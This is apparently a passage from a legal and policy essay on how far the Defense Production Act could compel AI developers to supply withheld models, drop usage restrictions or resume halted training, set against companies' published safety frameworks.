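OpenAI's clause applies when another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements for that type of danger if it judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. OpenAI hopes these conditions will prevent a race to the bottom.

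Google DeepMind considers other models, among other factors, when deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that its own release probably adds little danger if other publicly available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It doesn't promise to announce when it uses this argument or to remain more careful than the least careful developer. It also says that some safeguards protect society effectively only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

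An official who wants a withheld model might warn the company that a secret Chinese project is about to produce something similar. That warning could end Anthropic's duty to delay. It would be less useful under Google DeepMind's framework, whose argument about misuse relies on publicly available models. OpenAI's clause could cover a secret model, since it applies to models that someone has developed but not released. But OpenAI would have to confirm the facts rigorously and announce the change, which would be difficult if the evidence were classified.

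OpenAI also couldn't use its clause just because a government agency badly wanted the model, even for excellent reasons. Another developer would have to create the danger first.

### Meta and Microsoft

Meta says that if a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe, it "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated." This condition is more demanding than OpenAI's, because the safeguards have to exist and work. But Meta states only when it will go ahead. This reads naturally as a promise to wait until then, though a company that wanted to avoid the commitment might say it had never promised to stop work already under way.

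Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company promises a public report on each "closed or open" release of a frontier model. It lists "limited deployment" as a separate category, so it might be able to supply a model to a government agency without publishing a report.

Microsoft's wording is the plainest. If it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it "will pause development and deployment" until methods of reducing the risk have improved enough. The sentence makes no exception for competitors or for particular customers. On its face, a government that asked Microsoft to resume training would be asking it to break this promise, unless Microsoft decided that it had reduced the risk enough. Microsoft also expects to revise its framework significantly over time.

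### Consulting a government and obeying one

Several of these companies plan to inform or consult governments. Meta will give the relevant authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, "as appropriate." It also expects to work with officials on certain catastrophic risks because they know things the company doesn't. Google DeepMind may consult governments about how to develop and deploy its models responsibly. When OpenAI warned about Astra, it said it would work with government agencies to test what the model could do.

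In all these cases, officials provide or receive information, and the company still makes the decision. If an agency tests a model and concludes that it is safe to release, the company can disagree and withhold it, which it could not do if it had to follow the agency's conclusion.

The distinction is less clear when the company can't check what officials tell it. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. Officials who had seen the classified evidence could assure OpenAI that a model posed no nuclear danger, and the company would have little basis for disagreeing. But so far OpenAI has said only that it will heighten its safeguards in consultation with the government if a model has dangerous nuclear abilities. It hasn't agreed to lower them on the government's advice.

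Consultation may also make a later demand more likely, because a company that shares its test results for safety reasons tells the government that the withheld model exists and what it can do.

### What OpenAI's silence leaves open

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks specifies what the company would do if a government ordered it to release a model, hand one over or resume training. The question has become more urgent since OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares AI companies' safety practices, reviewers flagged the industry's move into military AI as an emerging risk.

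OpenAI's promise has no exception for governments, which could mean that it applies to them too, or that OpenAI simply didn't think about an order from its own government. The wording gives some support to the first reading. Whether OpenAI must halt at Critical depends on what the model can do, "irrespective of deployment plans," so it shouldn't matter who is waiting for the model. OpenAI also wrote a careful exception for reckless competitors and could have written one for governments. If the promise does apply to governments, it may help the company turn down a request, because an official couldn't point to an exemption.

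Even if OpenAI meant the promise to cover governments, a valid legal order would very probably override it. A company's legal duties still bind it when its published policy conflicts with them, even if the policy makes no exception for them. OpenAI comes closest to acknowledging this in the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists changes in the law among the reasons to reassess the framework. This reasoning doesn't extend to requests from officials who have no legal power to compel the company.

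OpenAI could also amend the promise before acting. Management decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework the same way it decides on releases, though the board can step in. Amending the promise is easier than using its exception, because OpenAI doesn't have to show that a rival has behaved recklessly or that its own safeguards would still be better than the rival's.

The public might learn of a change only after it is made. OpenAI gives itself up to 30 days to publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework and its reasons for them. It sets no such deadline for the Preparedness Framework, which contains the promise to halt.

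## What can the Defense Production Act make a company do?

The Defense Production Act lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. It also lets the president decide how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a fine or prison. Companies that comply get broad protection from lawsuits. The Act is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again.

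Congress passed the Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. Title I contains the powers to compel companies, Title III lets the government pay for more production, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, the original Act had four more titles, which Congress let expire in 1953. One of them allowed the government to requisition property. The government can therefore still use the Act to place an order with a company, but not to take its property.

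### Taking the government's orders and filling them first

The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* lets the president give priority to any contract the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." If the Air Force and an airline want the same engine parts, the Air Force gets them first. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency or show that the parts are scarce.

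The president can also require "acceptance and performance" of a priority order by anyone the president finds capable of carrying it out, because priority would mean little if the supplier could refuse the order. However, the statute grants this power "for the purpose of assuring such priority." One could read that phrase as covering only orders that compete with other customers' orders, or as letting the government demand anything a company is able to make. The difference matters a great deal for a model that a developer has never sold, since no other customer has an order for it.

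The Defense Production Act exempts employment contracts, so the government can order a company to deliver something but can't use the Act to make a particular engineer work on it.

### Allocating materials, services and facilities

The allocation power is the broadest of the three because it doesn't depend on a contract. The president may decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, whenever the president thinks national defense calls for it. Congress added services to the list in 1991.

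The Commerce Department's own rules, which it could amend, are narrower than the statute. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), the department uses allocation only when priority orders can't meet the need or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It can then make a company reserve capacity for government orders, cap how much of a resource anyone may use for a given purpose, or issue a directive. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions, which could cover almost anything.

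Congress barred the president from using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The president must also find that the defense need can't otherwise be met without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. This limit probably wouldn't affect an order to supply one agency, since such an order doesn't control distribution to the rest of the market.

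Title I also doesn't require anyone to help with chemical or biological warfare, a concern for AI developers, unless the president or a cabinet-level official designated by the president authorizes it. The president has delegated this decision to the secretary of defense, who may not delegate it further, so a junior procurement officer couldn't order a company to help with a biological weapon without the secretary's approval.

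### What counts as national defense, and as a service?

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describe national defense as programs for military and energy production or construction, military or infrastructure aid to foreign countries, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity." The term also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress added space to the definition in 1970, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009.

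The Act's definition of national defense is very broad. In 2022 President Biden used Title I to secure ingredients for infant formula. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. That history seems right, but the criticism wouldn't help a company much in court against a Pentagon order for a military program, which the definition clearly covers.

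Services include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" developing, producing, delivering or using an industrial resource or a critical technology item. They also include efforts needed for other national defense programs. A critical technology is any technology the president designates as essential to national defense, so the president has considerable control over how broad the definition is.

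Running an AI model for a government agency would very likely be a service. A data center is a building, so it falls under the definition of facilities. It's less clear how to classify model weights. The definition of materials includes products and "technical information" that goes with their use, but Congress was thinking of steel and machine parts when it first wrote the law.

### A rated order from start to finish

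Under Title I, the government compels companies mostly through rated orders, which are government orders with a priority rating attached. The president has divided the power to issue them among several departments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, for example, the Department of Health and Human Services covers health resources and the Department of Defense covers water. The Commerce Department covers everything that no other department does, which presumably includes AI. Commerce also lets the Defense Department place rated orders for its own programs.

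Suppose the Pentagon wants computing time from a cloud company whose machines are fully booked. It sends an order with a DO or DX rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the company must follow the priority rules. A DO order takes priority over all unrated orders, and a DX order takes priority over both. According to NDIA, a trade association for defense contractors, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, while very few programs qualify for DX. Most rated orders are therefore routine purchases from willing sellers.

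The company must then accept or reject the order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019), since amended, gave the company 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and required written reasons for any refusal. An emergency order could require an answer within 12 hours if a disaster was imminent, and within 6 if it had already happened.

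The company must refuse the order if it can't deliver by the date given, but it must then offer the earliest date it can manage. It is supposed to delay ordinary customers' orders to make room, so being fully booked with them is not an excuse. It must also refuse a date that would delay an earlier order with the same or a higher rating.

In some other cases the company may refuse if it wants to:

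- The buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
- It doesn't supply the item, or can't perform the service.
- It makes the item or provides the service only for its own use, and hasn't filled an order for it in the past two years.
- The buyer is another company that makes the item itself.

A developer that has kept a model to itself might be able to refuse an order on these grounds, but the regulation allows them only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce," so the department can override the refusal. They protect a company much better from an ordinary purchasing office than from an administration determined to get the product. The company could still argue that the statute itself doesn't allow the order.

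If the cloud company accepts, it must reschedule its other work as needed and pass the rating on to its suppliers, who must then prioritize the parts or services it needs. It may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders, or impose different terms. It can ask Commerce for an exemption for exceptional hardship, but must keep complying unless the department grants relief in writing.

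### What happens to a company that refuses

The criminal penalties are small. Anyone who willfully disobeys Title I, or an order under it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a leading AI developer, but its chief executive would take the prison term seriously. Because the disobedience has to be willful, a company that misunderstood an order in good faith would have a defense.

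If the government wants the product and not just a punishment, the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* and the section after it let the president ask a federal court to order compliance. If the president shows that a company has broken the Act or is about to, the order "shall be granted without bond," so the government doesn't have to put up money in case it turns out to be wrong. A company that disobeyed the order would be in contempt, and the court could keep raising the fines until it complied.

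The company could use the same hearing to argue that the order was unlawful. This might be its best chance to do so, but it would first have to refuse to comply with the order and risk prosecution.

### What happens to a company that obeys

Under the U.S. Code, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later rules the order invalid.

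The obvious beneficiary is a manufacturer that delivers late to ordinary customers because it had to serve the military first. In 1976 a federal appeals court ruled on such a case, Eastern Air Lines' suit against McDonnell Douglas over late jets. It held that the delays could be excusable even though the government had used informal requests, not formal orders, to put military work first during the Vietnam War.

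An AI company could benefit in a similar way. Suppose its contracts with business customers say it won't release a certain model until it has installed safeguards, and the government then orders it to hand the model over. If the order caused the breach, the customers probably couldn't collect damages. The wording also seems to cover penalties under state law, such as those California can impose on a developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. No such case has tested this.

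The protection doesn't stop employees from resigning or customers from leaving, and it might not cover a company that handed over a model because an official requested it without issuing an order. The government also doesn't have to reimburse a company for its losses. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against Agent Orange manufacturers who wanted the government to repay what they had spent settling veterans' claims. It said that this part of the Act gave them immunity from liability but no right to be repaid.

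Still, a developer that doubts whether an order is legal has an incentive to obey it, even if that means breaking a safety promise. Obeying gives it a strong legal defense if the order turns out to be illegal, while refusing may be a crime if the order is legal.

### The power to demand information

Title VII lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer or enforce the Act, including to study whether American industry can support national defense. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and establish that no government agency already has adequate data. A company can ask the government to keep the information it provides confidential, but the president may still disclose it if withholding it would be against the interest of national defense.

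President Biden relied on this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI, which directed the Commerce Department to make developers of the most powerful models report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the statute still grants the power.

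That order did not require developers to release a model or stop training one, so they could comply with it and still keep any promise to pause or withhold. But the government would have learned from the reports, as from voluntary consultation, which withheld models it could ask for.

### How presidents have used the Act

During the Korean War, the government used the Act to ration steel, copper and aluminum among manufacturers so that there was enough for weapons production. For a time, the Act also covered livestock slaughter and meat allocation. In 1953, Congress removed the meat provisions and largely ended the government's control over civilian markets, but kept the exception for scarce materials.

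The most dramatic recent use of the Act came during the pandemic. In March 2020, President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the Act's test for controlling the civilian market, and gave the health secretary the power to prioritize and allocate medical supplies nationwide. That month he also told the secretary to make General Motors accept orders for ventilators. General Motors doesn't normally make ventilators, but it was already working with a ventilator company to build them, so the order is a weaker precedent than it may seem for demanding something a company has never sold. The government was speeding up work the company had agreed to do, which is easier than forcing a company to do work it thinks is dangerous.

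The prominent uses of the Act in 2026 have mostly involved money or cooperation. In June, Trump invoked it for munitions after the war with Iran had strained American stocks, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* quotes the memorandum, in which Trump found that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense." The Act requires this finding before the president can arrange voluntary agreements among companies, but not for a rated order.

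In October the administration turned to energy, offering companies money that they presumably wanted. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries under Title III. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) reported that experts doubted this would do much to lower fuel prices. Two weeks later, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

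The government has plenty of experience with placing rated orders for ordinary military goods and paying companies to produce more, but much less with ordering a company to supply something the company has decided not to sell. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reported Trump's view that the Act and existing national security laws already give the government enough power to deal with threats from AI. Experts warned that nobody had tested these tools on frontier models.

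### Is the Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force, but only until September 30, 2026. Congress has always given the Act an expiry date, and has recently extended it a few months at a time. The Act lapsed in October 2025. The following month Congress revived it until January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December 2025 Congress extended it to the current date, according to the report's 2026 update.

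The latest extension is in the stopgap law that funds the government this fall. A clause in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the deadline from September 30 to December 11. According to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and the president signed it on September 2.

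As of November 30, Congress had not passed another extension. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that lawmakers were discussing a new stopgap until February or March. Such a law could easily extend the Act too, as the last one did, but it would need a clause to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend the Act for five years and change some of its powers.

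A lapse would end the general power to issue new rated orders, but some other provisions would survive. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* keeps the protection from liability, the rules on voluntary agreements and the limit on chemical and biological warfare work. A separate law preserves the president's power over energy supplies. The power to demand information would last two more years, and the government could still prosecute a company that refused an order while the Act was in force. A developer that received an order on December 10 therefore couldn't safely ignore it and wait for the Act to expire the next day.

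## Could an order lawfully reach a withheld model or a halted training run?

No court has ruled on whether the Defense Production Act lets the government demand a model that a developer has withheld, or make a developer resume training. The government would almost certainly win priority access to a model already on sale, and it has a decent case for getting that model without its usage restrictions. Its case for a withheld model depends heavily on whether the developer has already shared the model with outsiders. The government's case is weakest when it wants the developer to build something, whether by retraining a model or restarting a halted run.

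The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic might have led to a court ruling, but the administration apparently dropped its threat to use the Act, according to Lawfare. The arguments on both sides therefore come from lawyers and scholars.

### Does the Act cover things a company doesn't sell?

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* the day after the Pentagon made its threat. He asks whether the Act lets the government make a company supply a product it doesn't already make and, for each demand, whether the government wants an existing product or a new one.

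If the government wants an existing product on different terms, it can use the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. If it wants a new product, the Act must cover things the company doesn't already make, and the Act's text is unclear on this.

James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, had examined that text five years earlier in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) and concluded that it can be read either way. The Act gives priority to "performance under contracts or orders," and the word "under" suggests that a contract already exists. But the same sentence lets the president require companies to accept orders, which would be odd if the power covered only contracts they had already accepted.

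Federal emergency and homeland security officials seem to take the broad view that companies must accept new orders even for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker objects that if Congress meant this, it should have said so clearly. The pandemic didn't settle the question, because General Motors and Ford made ventilators in partnership with companies that already produced them.

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that the Commerce Department's exception for things a company doesn't supply appears only in agency regulations, so it wouldn't limit a president who acts by executive order either. A developer challenging such an order would have to rely on the statute itself.

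A developer probably couldn't win by arguing that the Defense Production Act doesn't cover AI at all. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024), Congress widened the Act's definition of critical infrastructure to include "cyber-based" systems after a commission had named computing equipment and software among the things that needed protection. Rozenshtein notes that President Biden's use of the Act also makes the argument harder, although Biden used it only to collect information from AI developers.

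### Models already on sale

Priority access to a released model is the easy case, because the ordinary purpose of a rated order is to get an agency the same product as other customers, but sooner. The Defense Department rates about 300,000 contracts a year, according to Baker, and the government regularly uses this power to buy software and IT services.

The developer's best objection would be procedural. Under a 2012 executive order, departments may use the president's Title I powers only for programs that the responsible secretary has determined in writing to be necessary or appropriate for national defense. A court might block an order if nobody had made that determination, but the secretary could then make it and reissue the order. The developer would have little reason to contest the order, since priority access doesn't conflict with any safety promise and the Act doesn't make a company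 accept less than a fair price.

Usage restrictions are a harder case. The government would argue that Claude without Anthropic's restrictions is still Claude, with the same weights and abilities, and that it only wants different contract terms. The allocation power lets the president set conditions, and dropping a restriction could be one of them.

Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could also cite the Commerce rule that lets a company refuse a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, though the department can override that too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk." Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

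Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, is much more skeptical. Grantham-Philips, in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, quotes him as saying that the government has never used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considers unsafe. He expected the government to lose if the dispute went to court.

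Dodge may well be right about the history, but there is little of it. Baker found no apparent use of the allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate civilian aircraft for emergency use. Courts have therefore had almost no chance to decide which conditions a president may set.

Anthropic's dealings with the government also hurt its argument. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) notes that the company had already given government customers terms that permitted uses it denied to civilians, such as analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. If Anthropic can change some restrictions for one customer, it's hard to argue that the restrictions are part of what Claude is. The company could still say that it had never waived the two restrictions that remained in dispute.

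### A finished model that nobody has bought

Rozenshtein wrote about a model already on sale. Extending his reasoning to a finished but withheld model gives a mixed answer, because the model exists but the company doesn't supply it.

The government would stress that the withheld model already exists, so the developer wouldn't have to design a product or open a factory and could give an agency access in an afternoon. This avoids much of Baker's worry about products that a company doesn't ordinarily make.

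The developer would answer that the Act governs the order in which customers are served, and that a model that isn't for sale has no customers, price or terms of sale. On this reading, the government can claim priority over a company's other customers but can't force the company to start selling a product.

This seems to be the better reading of the priority power, but it doesn't settle how far the allocation power extends, since that power isn't tied to contracts or other customers.

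The answer may depend largely on whether a model that only employees use already counts as a service. The Act's definition of services doesn't mention customers, so a developer that runs a model for its own researchers is arguably performing the service already. The government could then ask it to do the same for officials.

The Commerce exception for services that a company performs only for itself would give the developer a defense. But the Act itself probably covers such services, because Commerce would otherwise have had little need for the exception.

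Sharing the model with a few outsiders would weaken that defense. In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026), the company instead gave it to a select group of private organizations and, after negotiations with the White House, to the federal government. The government didn't need an order, but if the talks had failed, it could have argued that Anthropic was already supplying Mythos to others and that it only wanted to be included.

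That would have made the dispute about terms, where the government's position is stronger. Safety frameworks encourage limited releases like this one, so a developer that follows its framework carefully may make it easier for the government to demand its withheld model. The developer could argue that lending a model to testers isn't the same as filling orders for it, especially if the testers weren't paying.

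Ball and Frazier doubt that the government can use the Act to make a developer hand over a model. Writing about a proposal for the government to vet new models before release, they conclude that compelled disclosure doesn't fit neatly into any of the Act's powers, partly because general vetting has little direct connection to a specific defense effort. That reason is persuasive for vetting, but it wouldn't help a developer much if a military command ordered a model for use in its own operations.

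The government might instead try the Act's power to demand information. Baker considers this power clear and strong, and suggests the government could use it to forecast AI breakthroughs. Bullock and colleagues reject two common objections to using it on AI developers, that the Act is only about production and that AI isn't a national emergency. Ball and Frazier read the power more narrowly, as a way to help administer the Act, for instance by finding weak points in supply chains.

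Even if Baker and Bullock are right, inspecting a model isn't the same as using it. An agency that obtained a model's weights as information and then used them would be taking delivery of a product without paying for it and calling that an inspection. If the developer ever found out, a court might quickly recognize the inspection as a pretext.

The government would find it harder to demand a model's weights than to demand access to the model. Leading developers mostly sell access to their best models through their own servers, not copies, so a demand for the weights looks like a demand for a new product even when the model is on sale. It also resembles requisition, which the Act no longer allows. The government would argue that it was buying a copy and leaving the developer with the original. But a copy of the weights is most of what the developer has to protect, so a judge might not be persuaded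 by that distinction.

The developer probably has the better argument if the government wants the weights of a model that no outsider has ever used, but the government probably does if it wants access to a model that selected customers already use.

### Removing safeguards

An agency might want a model without the safeguards that stop it from helping with certain tasks. How hard such an order is to justify depends on the safeguard. A developer can switch off a filter for one customer without changing the model, so the government would call this the existing product with one feature turned off. Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from some of its filters, so it would have trouble claiming that it never offers its models this way.

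A model's trained tendency to refuse is part of its weights. Lee and colleagues argue that removing such safeguards produces a fundamentally different system rather than the same one with fewer restrictions, and that it may behave unpredictably when officials use it to choose targets or conduct surveillance. If they are right, the government is asking for a new product, and Baker's doubts about the text apply.

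The government may be able to get around this by asking for a version of the model with little or no refusal training, if officials learn that one exists. Developers commonly keep such versions because they need them to test how much harm the model could do. The developer wouldn't have to remove anything, and the demand would then be for a finished model that the company uses only internally.

The developer could argue that such a version is a laboratory instrument that it never meant anyone to rely on for real work. This is a fair point about safety, but its relevance under the Act is less clear, because the Act does not specify whether a product has to be ready for customers.

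### Retraining and the Apple cases

Rozenshtein thinks an order to retrain a model to behave as the government wants looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government's best argument again rests on the definition of services, which includes developing a critical technology. It could say it was ordering a service the company performs every day, and that the new model was simply the result.

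The government could also argue that Anthropic has done similar work before. Lee and colleagues describe Claude Gov, a version of Claude that Anthropic fine-tuned for national security work and gave fewer restrictions than the civilian version. Anthropic would therefore find it hard to claim that it doesn't offer customization, but it could reply that it chose which changes to make and that accepting some jobs doesn't oblige it to accept all of them.

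Rozenshtein's closest comparison is with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused, concluding that the government wanted the court to give it a power that Congress had chosen not to grant. The FBI dropped its best-known case, in California, after finding another way into the phone, so the higher courts never settled the question.

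The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. That law fills gaps in other laws and doesn't itself give the government power to make companies produce things. The government would be in a stronger position than the FBI was if it used the Defense Production Act, which does give it that power. Rozenshtein still thinks judges may balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

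The Apple cases help a developer most when an order would require it to create something, as the order to Apple would have. They help less with a withheld model, which already exists. An AI developer might also find it harder than Apple did to avoid a final ruling. The FBI could get into the phone without Apple, but an agency that wants a particular model can't get it elsewhere unless a rival has something close enough.

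### Restarting a halted training run

Applying Rozenshtein's questions to a halted training run also goes beyond his analysis. The finished model doesn't exist yet, so the government can't say it is demanding an existing product on new terms. The developer therefore starts in a stronger position than it would with a withheld model.

The government has some decent arguments. It could call the training a service, since the definition includes development. It could also argue that the order would only make the developer finish its own project, since the developer had planned the run, bought the computing power and already begun. The ventilator order to General Motors is at least somewhat similar.

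The Act's history also helps the government. Bullock and colleagues note that during the pandemic, officials used the priority power to stimulate production, not to prevent it. They write that ordering companies to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. An order to resume training might therefore fit the Act's traditional use better than an order to pause.

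The developer would say that General Motors had been willing to do the work. It could also repeat its argument about priority. The developer halted the training run because it thought the work was dangerous, not because other orders were delaying it, so giving the government's order priority would not remove its reason for stopping.

The order would also be hard to write. A buyer can specify what a jet engine must do, but nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do after training. The government could instead order a certain amount of training. The developer might then do the required training but produce a poor model, and officials would struggle to prove that it had done so deliberately.

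The engineers could also leave, because the Act exempts employment contracts. Much of what they know about a training run isn't written down. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay on how far the government could coerce AI developers, emphasizes this tacit knowledge.

The government might have more success demanding what a halted training run leaves behind. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, and demanding a partly trained copy would resemble demanding a withheld model. Officials could also use the allocation power to claim the computing capacity left idle by the halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that the Act, read literally, appears to let the government take over computing resources for its own project, but notes that people dispute whether it could do so without Congress or the courts.

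With the saved copy of the partly trained model, the training code and enough computing power, a government could try to finish the run itself. It would need several orders instead of one, each with its own legal problems. But no judge would have to order unwilling people to build something they consider dangerous, which is probably the hardest order to get from a court.

### Limits from outside the Act

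A developer could also argue that the Constitution, or the way courts interpret broad statutes, rules out an order that the Act seems to allow.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast power from ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government would answer that Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that presidents could direct parts of the economy. That answer is strong for priority access but much weaker for restarting a training run, because nobody in Congress in 1950 was considering whether a president could make a company build a machine it thought was dangerous.

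The leading case on presidential power, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, dates from the Korean War, as does the Act. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion became the standard framework. Under it, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants.

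A president who issued an order under the Defense Production Act would be claiming Congress's authorization, so *Youngstown* would add little if the Act clearly covered the demand. *Youngstown* matters more if the Act doesn't clearly cover it, because the president might then claim an inherent power to take a model for national security. That claim would be very difficult under *Youngstown*, since Congress once provided a way to requisition property and let it lapse.

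The First Amendment argument is that training a model involves choices about what to express. If so, an order to remove Claude's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would force Anthropic to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices algorithms make about what to show people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled.

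This argument is strongest against an order to retrain a model, because the government would be dictating the model's values. It is weaker against an order to hand over a withheld model. That order wouldn't change what the model expresses, and an agency's staff using it on a classified network would be unlikely to mistake its answers for the company's opinions.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. It isn't clear whether intellectual property counts, according to a separate article in Lawfare. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that patent owners couldn't bring a constitutional claim against the government for infringement. Even a successful claim would do little to help a developer keep a safety promise, because the usual remedy is money and the government would still have the model.

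Baker lists a few other likely challenges, including the argument that a power unused for decades has lapsed, which American courts very rarely accept. He also asks whether the Act can override health and safety laws, since Congress usually says explicitly when one statute should override others. A developer might cite California's requirement that it follow its own safety framework, but a valid federal order would probably override a conflicting state law.

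Congress could narrow the Act. The bill to extend it for five years would let the president use Title I's priority power only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. But the president declares national emergencies, so the change might only require the president to declare one before using the power.

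### How a company would fight an order

A company that refused an order would risk prosecution. Bullock therefore expected Anthropic to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein notes that courts can sometimes grant these within days. The Act lets federal courts block unlawful orders, so a developer wouldn't have to wait for the government to sue it.

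To get a restraining order, the developer would have to show that it was likely to win and that without the order it would suffer harm that a later ruling couldn't repair. The judge would also consider the public interest, and courts give the military's views a lot of weight there. In 2008 the Supreme Court lifted some restrictions that lower courts had imposed to protect whales from the Navy's sonar, because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training was more important. A general who testified that soldiers needed a model urgently would be hard to contradict, particularly if the reasons were classified.

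Complying under protest makes sense when the developer can undo what it has done. If an agency uses a model through the company's servers, the company can cut off access after winning in court, though it can't reverse what the agency did in the meantime.

Handing over the weights is different because the agency could copy them to a classified network within hours. If a court later ordered officials to delete every copy, the developer would have no good way to check that they had. The government might even argue that the court had little left to prevent. The developer would therefore need a ruling before delivery, and its best argument for getting one would be that delivery can't be reversed.

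Whether a developer had time to challenge an order in court would depend on the type of order. The deadline for answering an ordinary rated order is long enough to get before a judge, but an emergency order may leave only hours. Anthropic's suit over the Pentagon's other measures gives some idea of how quickly a court might act. The company sued on March 9, 2026, and had a preliminary injunction against those measures by April, according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026). A wait of a few weeks would be far too long if the developer had to hand over a model's weights within days.

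A developer could try to gain time by offering the agency access on the developer's own servers, with its own monitoring, until the court ruled. This would meet some of the agency's stated need and make the developer look reasonable. But the agency would then be using a model that the developer had promised to withhold, so the developer would be giving up part of its promise to protect the rest.

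Obeying an order also has legal risks. Baker thinks the Act's protection from liability doesn't cover tort claims, such as a lawsuit by someone the product injured, though the wording is broad enough that a court might disagree. If Baker is right, plaintiffs would have a strong reason to sue a developer that had publicly called its model too dangerous to release and then released it to an agency.

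Many disputes would never reach a court ruling. Baker observes that having a power available is sometimes enough for the government to get results through consultation, and Rozenshtein thinks legal uncertainty may have been the point of the Pentagon's threat. For the company, a lawsuit is expensive, could expose trade secrets and might set an unfavorable precedent. The government also has reasons to avoid a ruling, since a loss would weaken its later threats.

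An order to resume a halted training run would give the developer a little more time to go to court than an order to hand over weights, because training takes weeks or months and a judge could stop it partway through. But the developer would still have a more capable model than the one it had decided was dangerous enough to stop training, and it would have to protect that model from theft and from any later government order.

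## What happened when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act?

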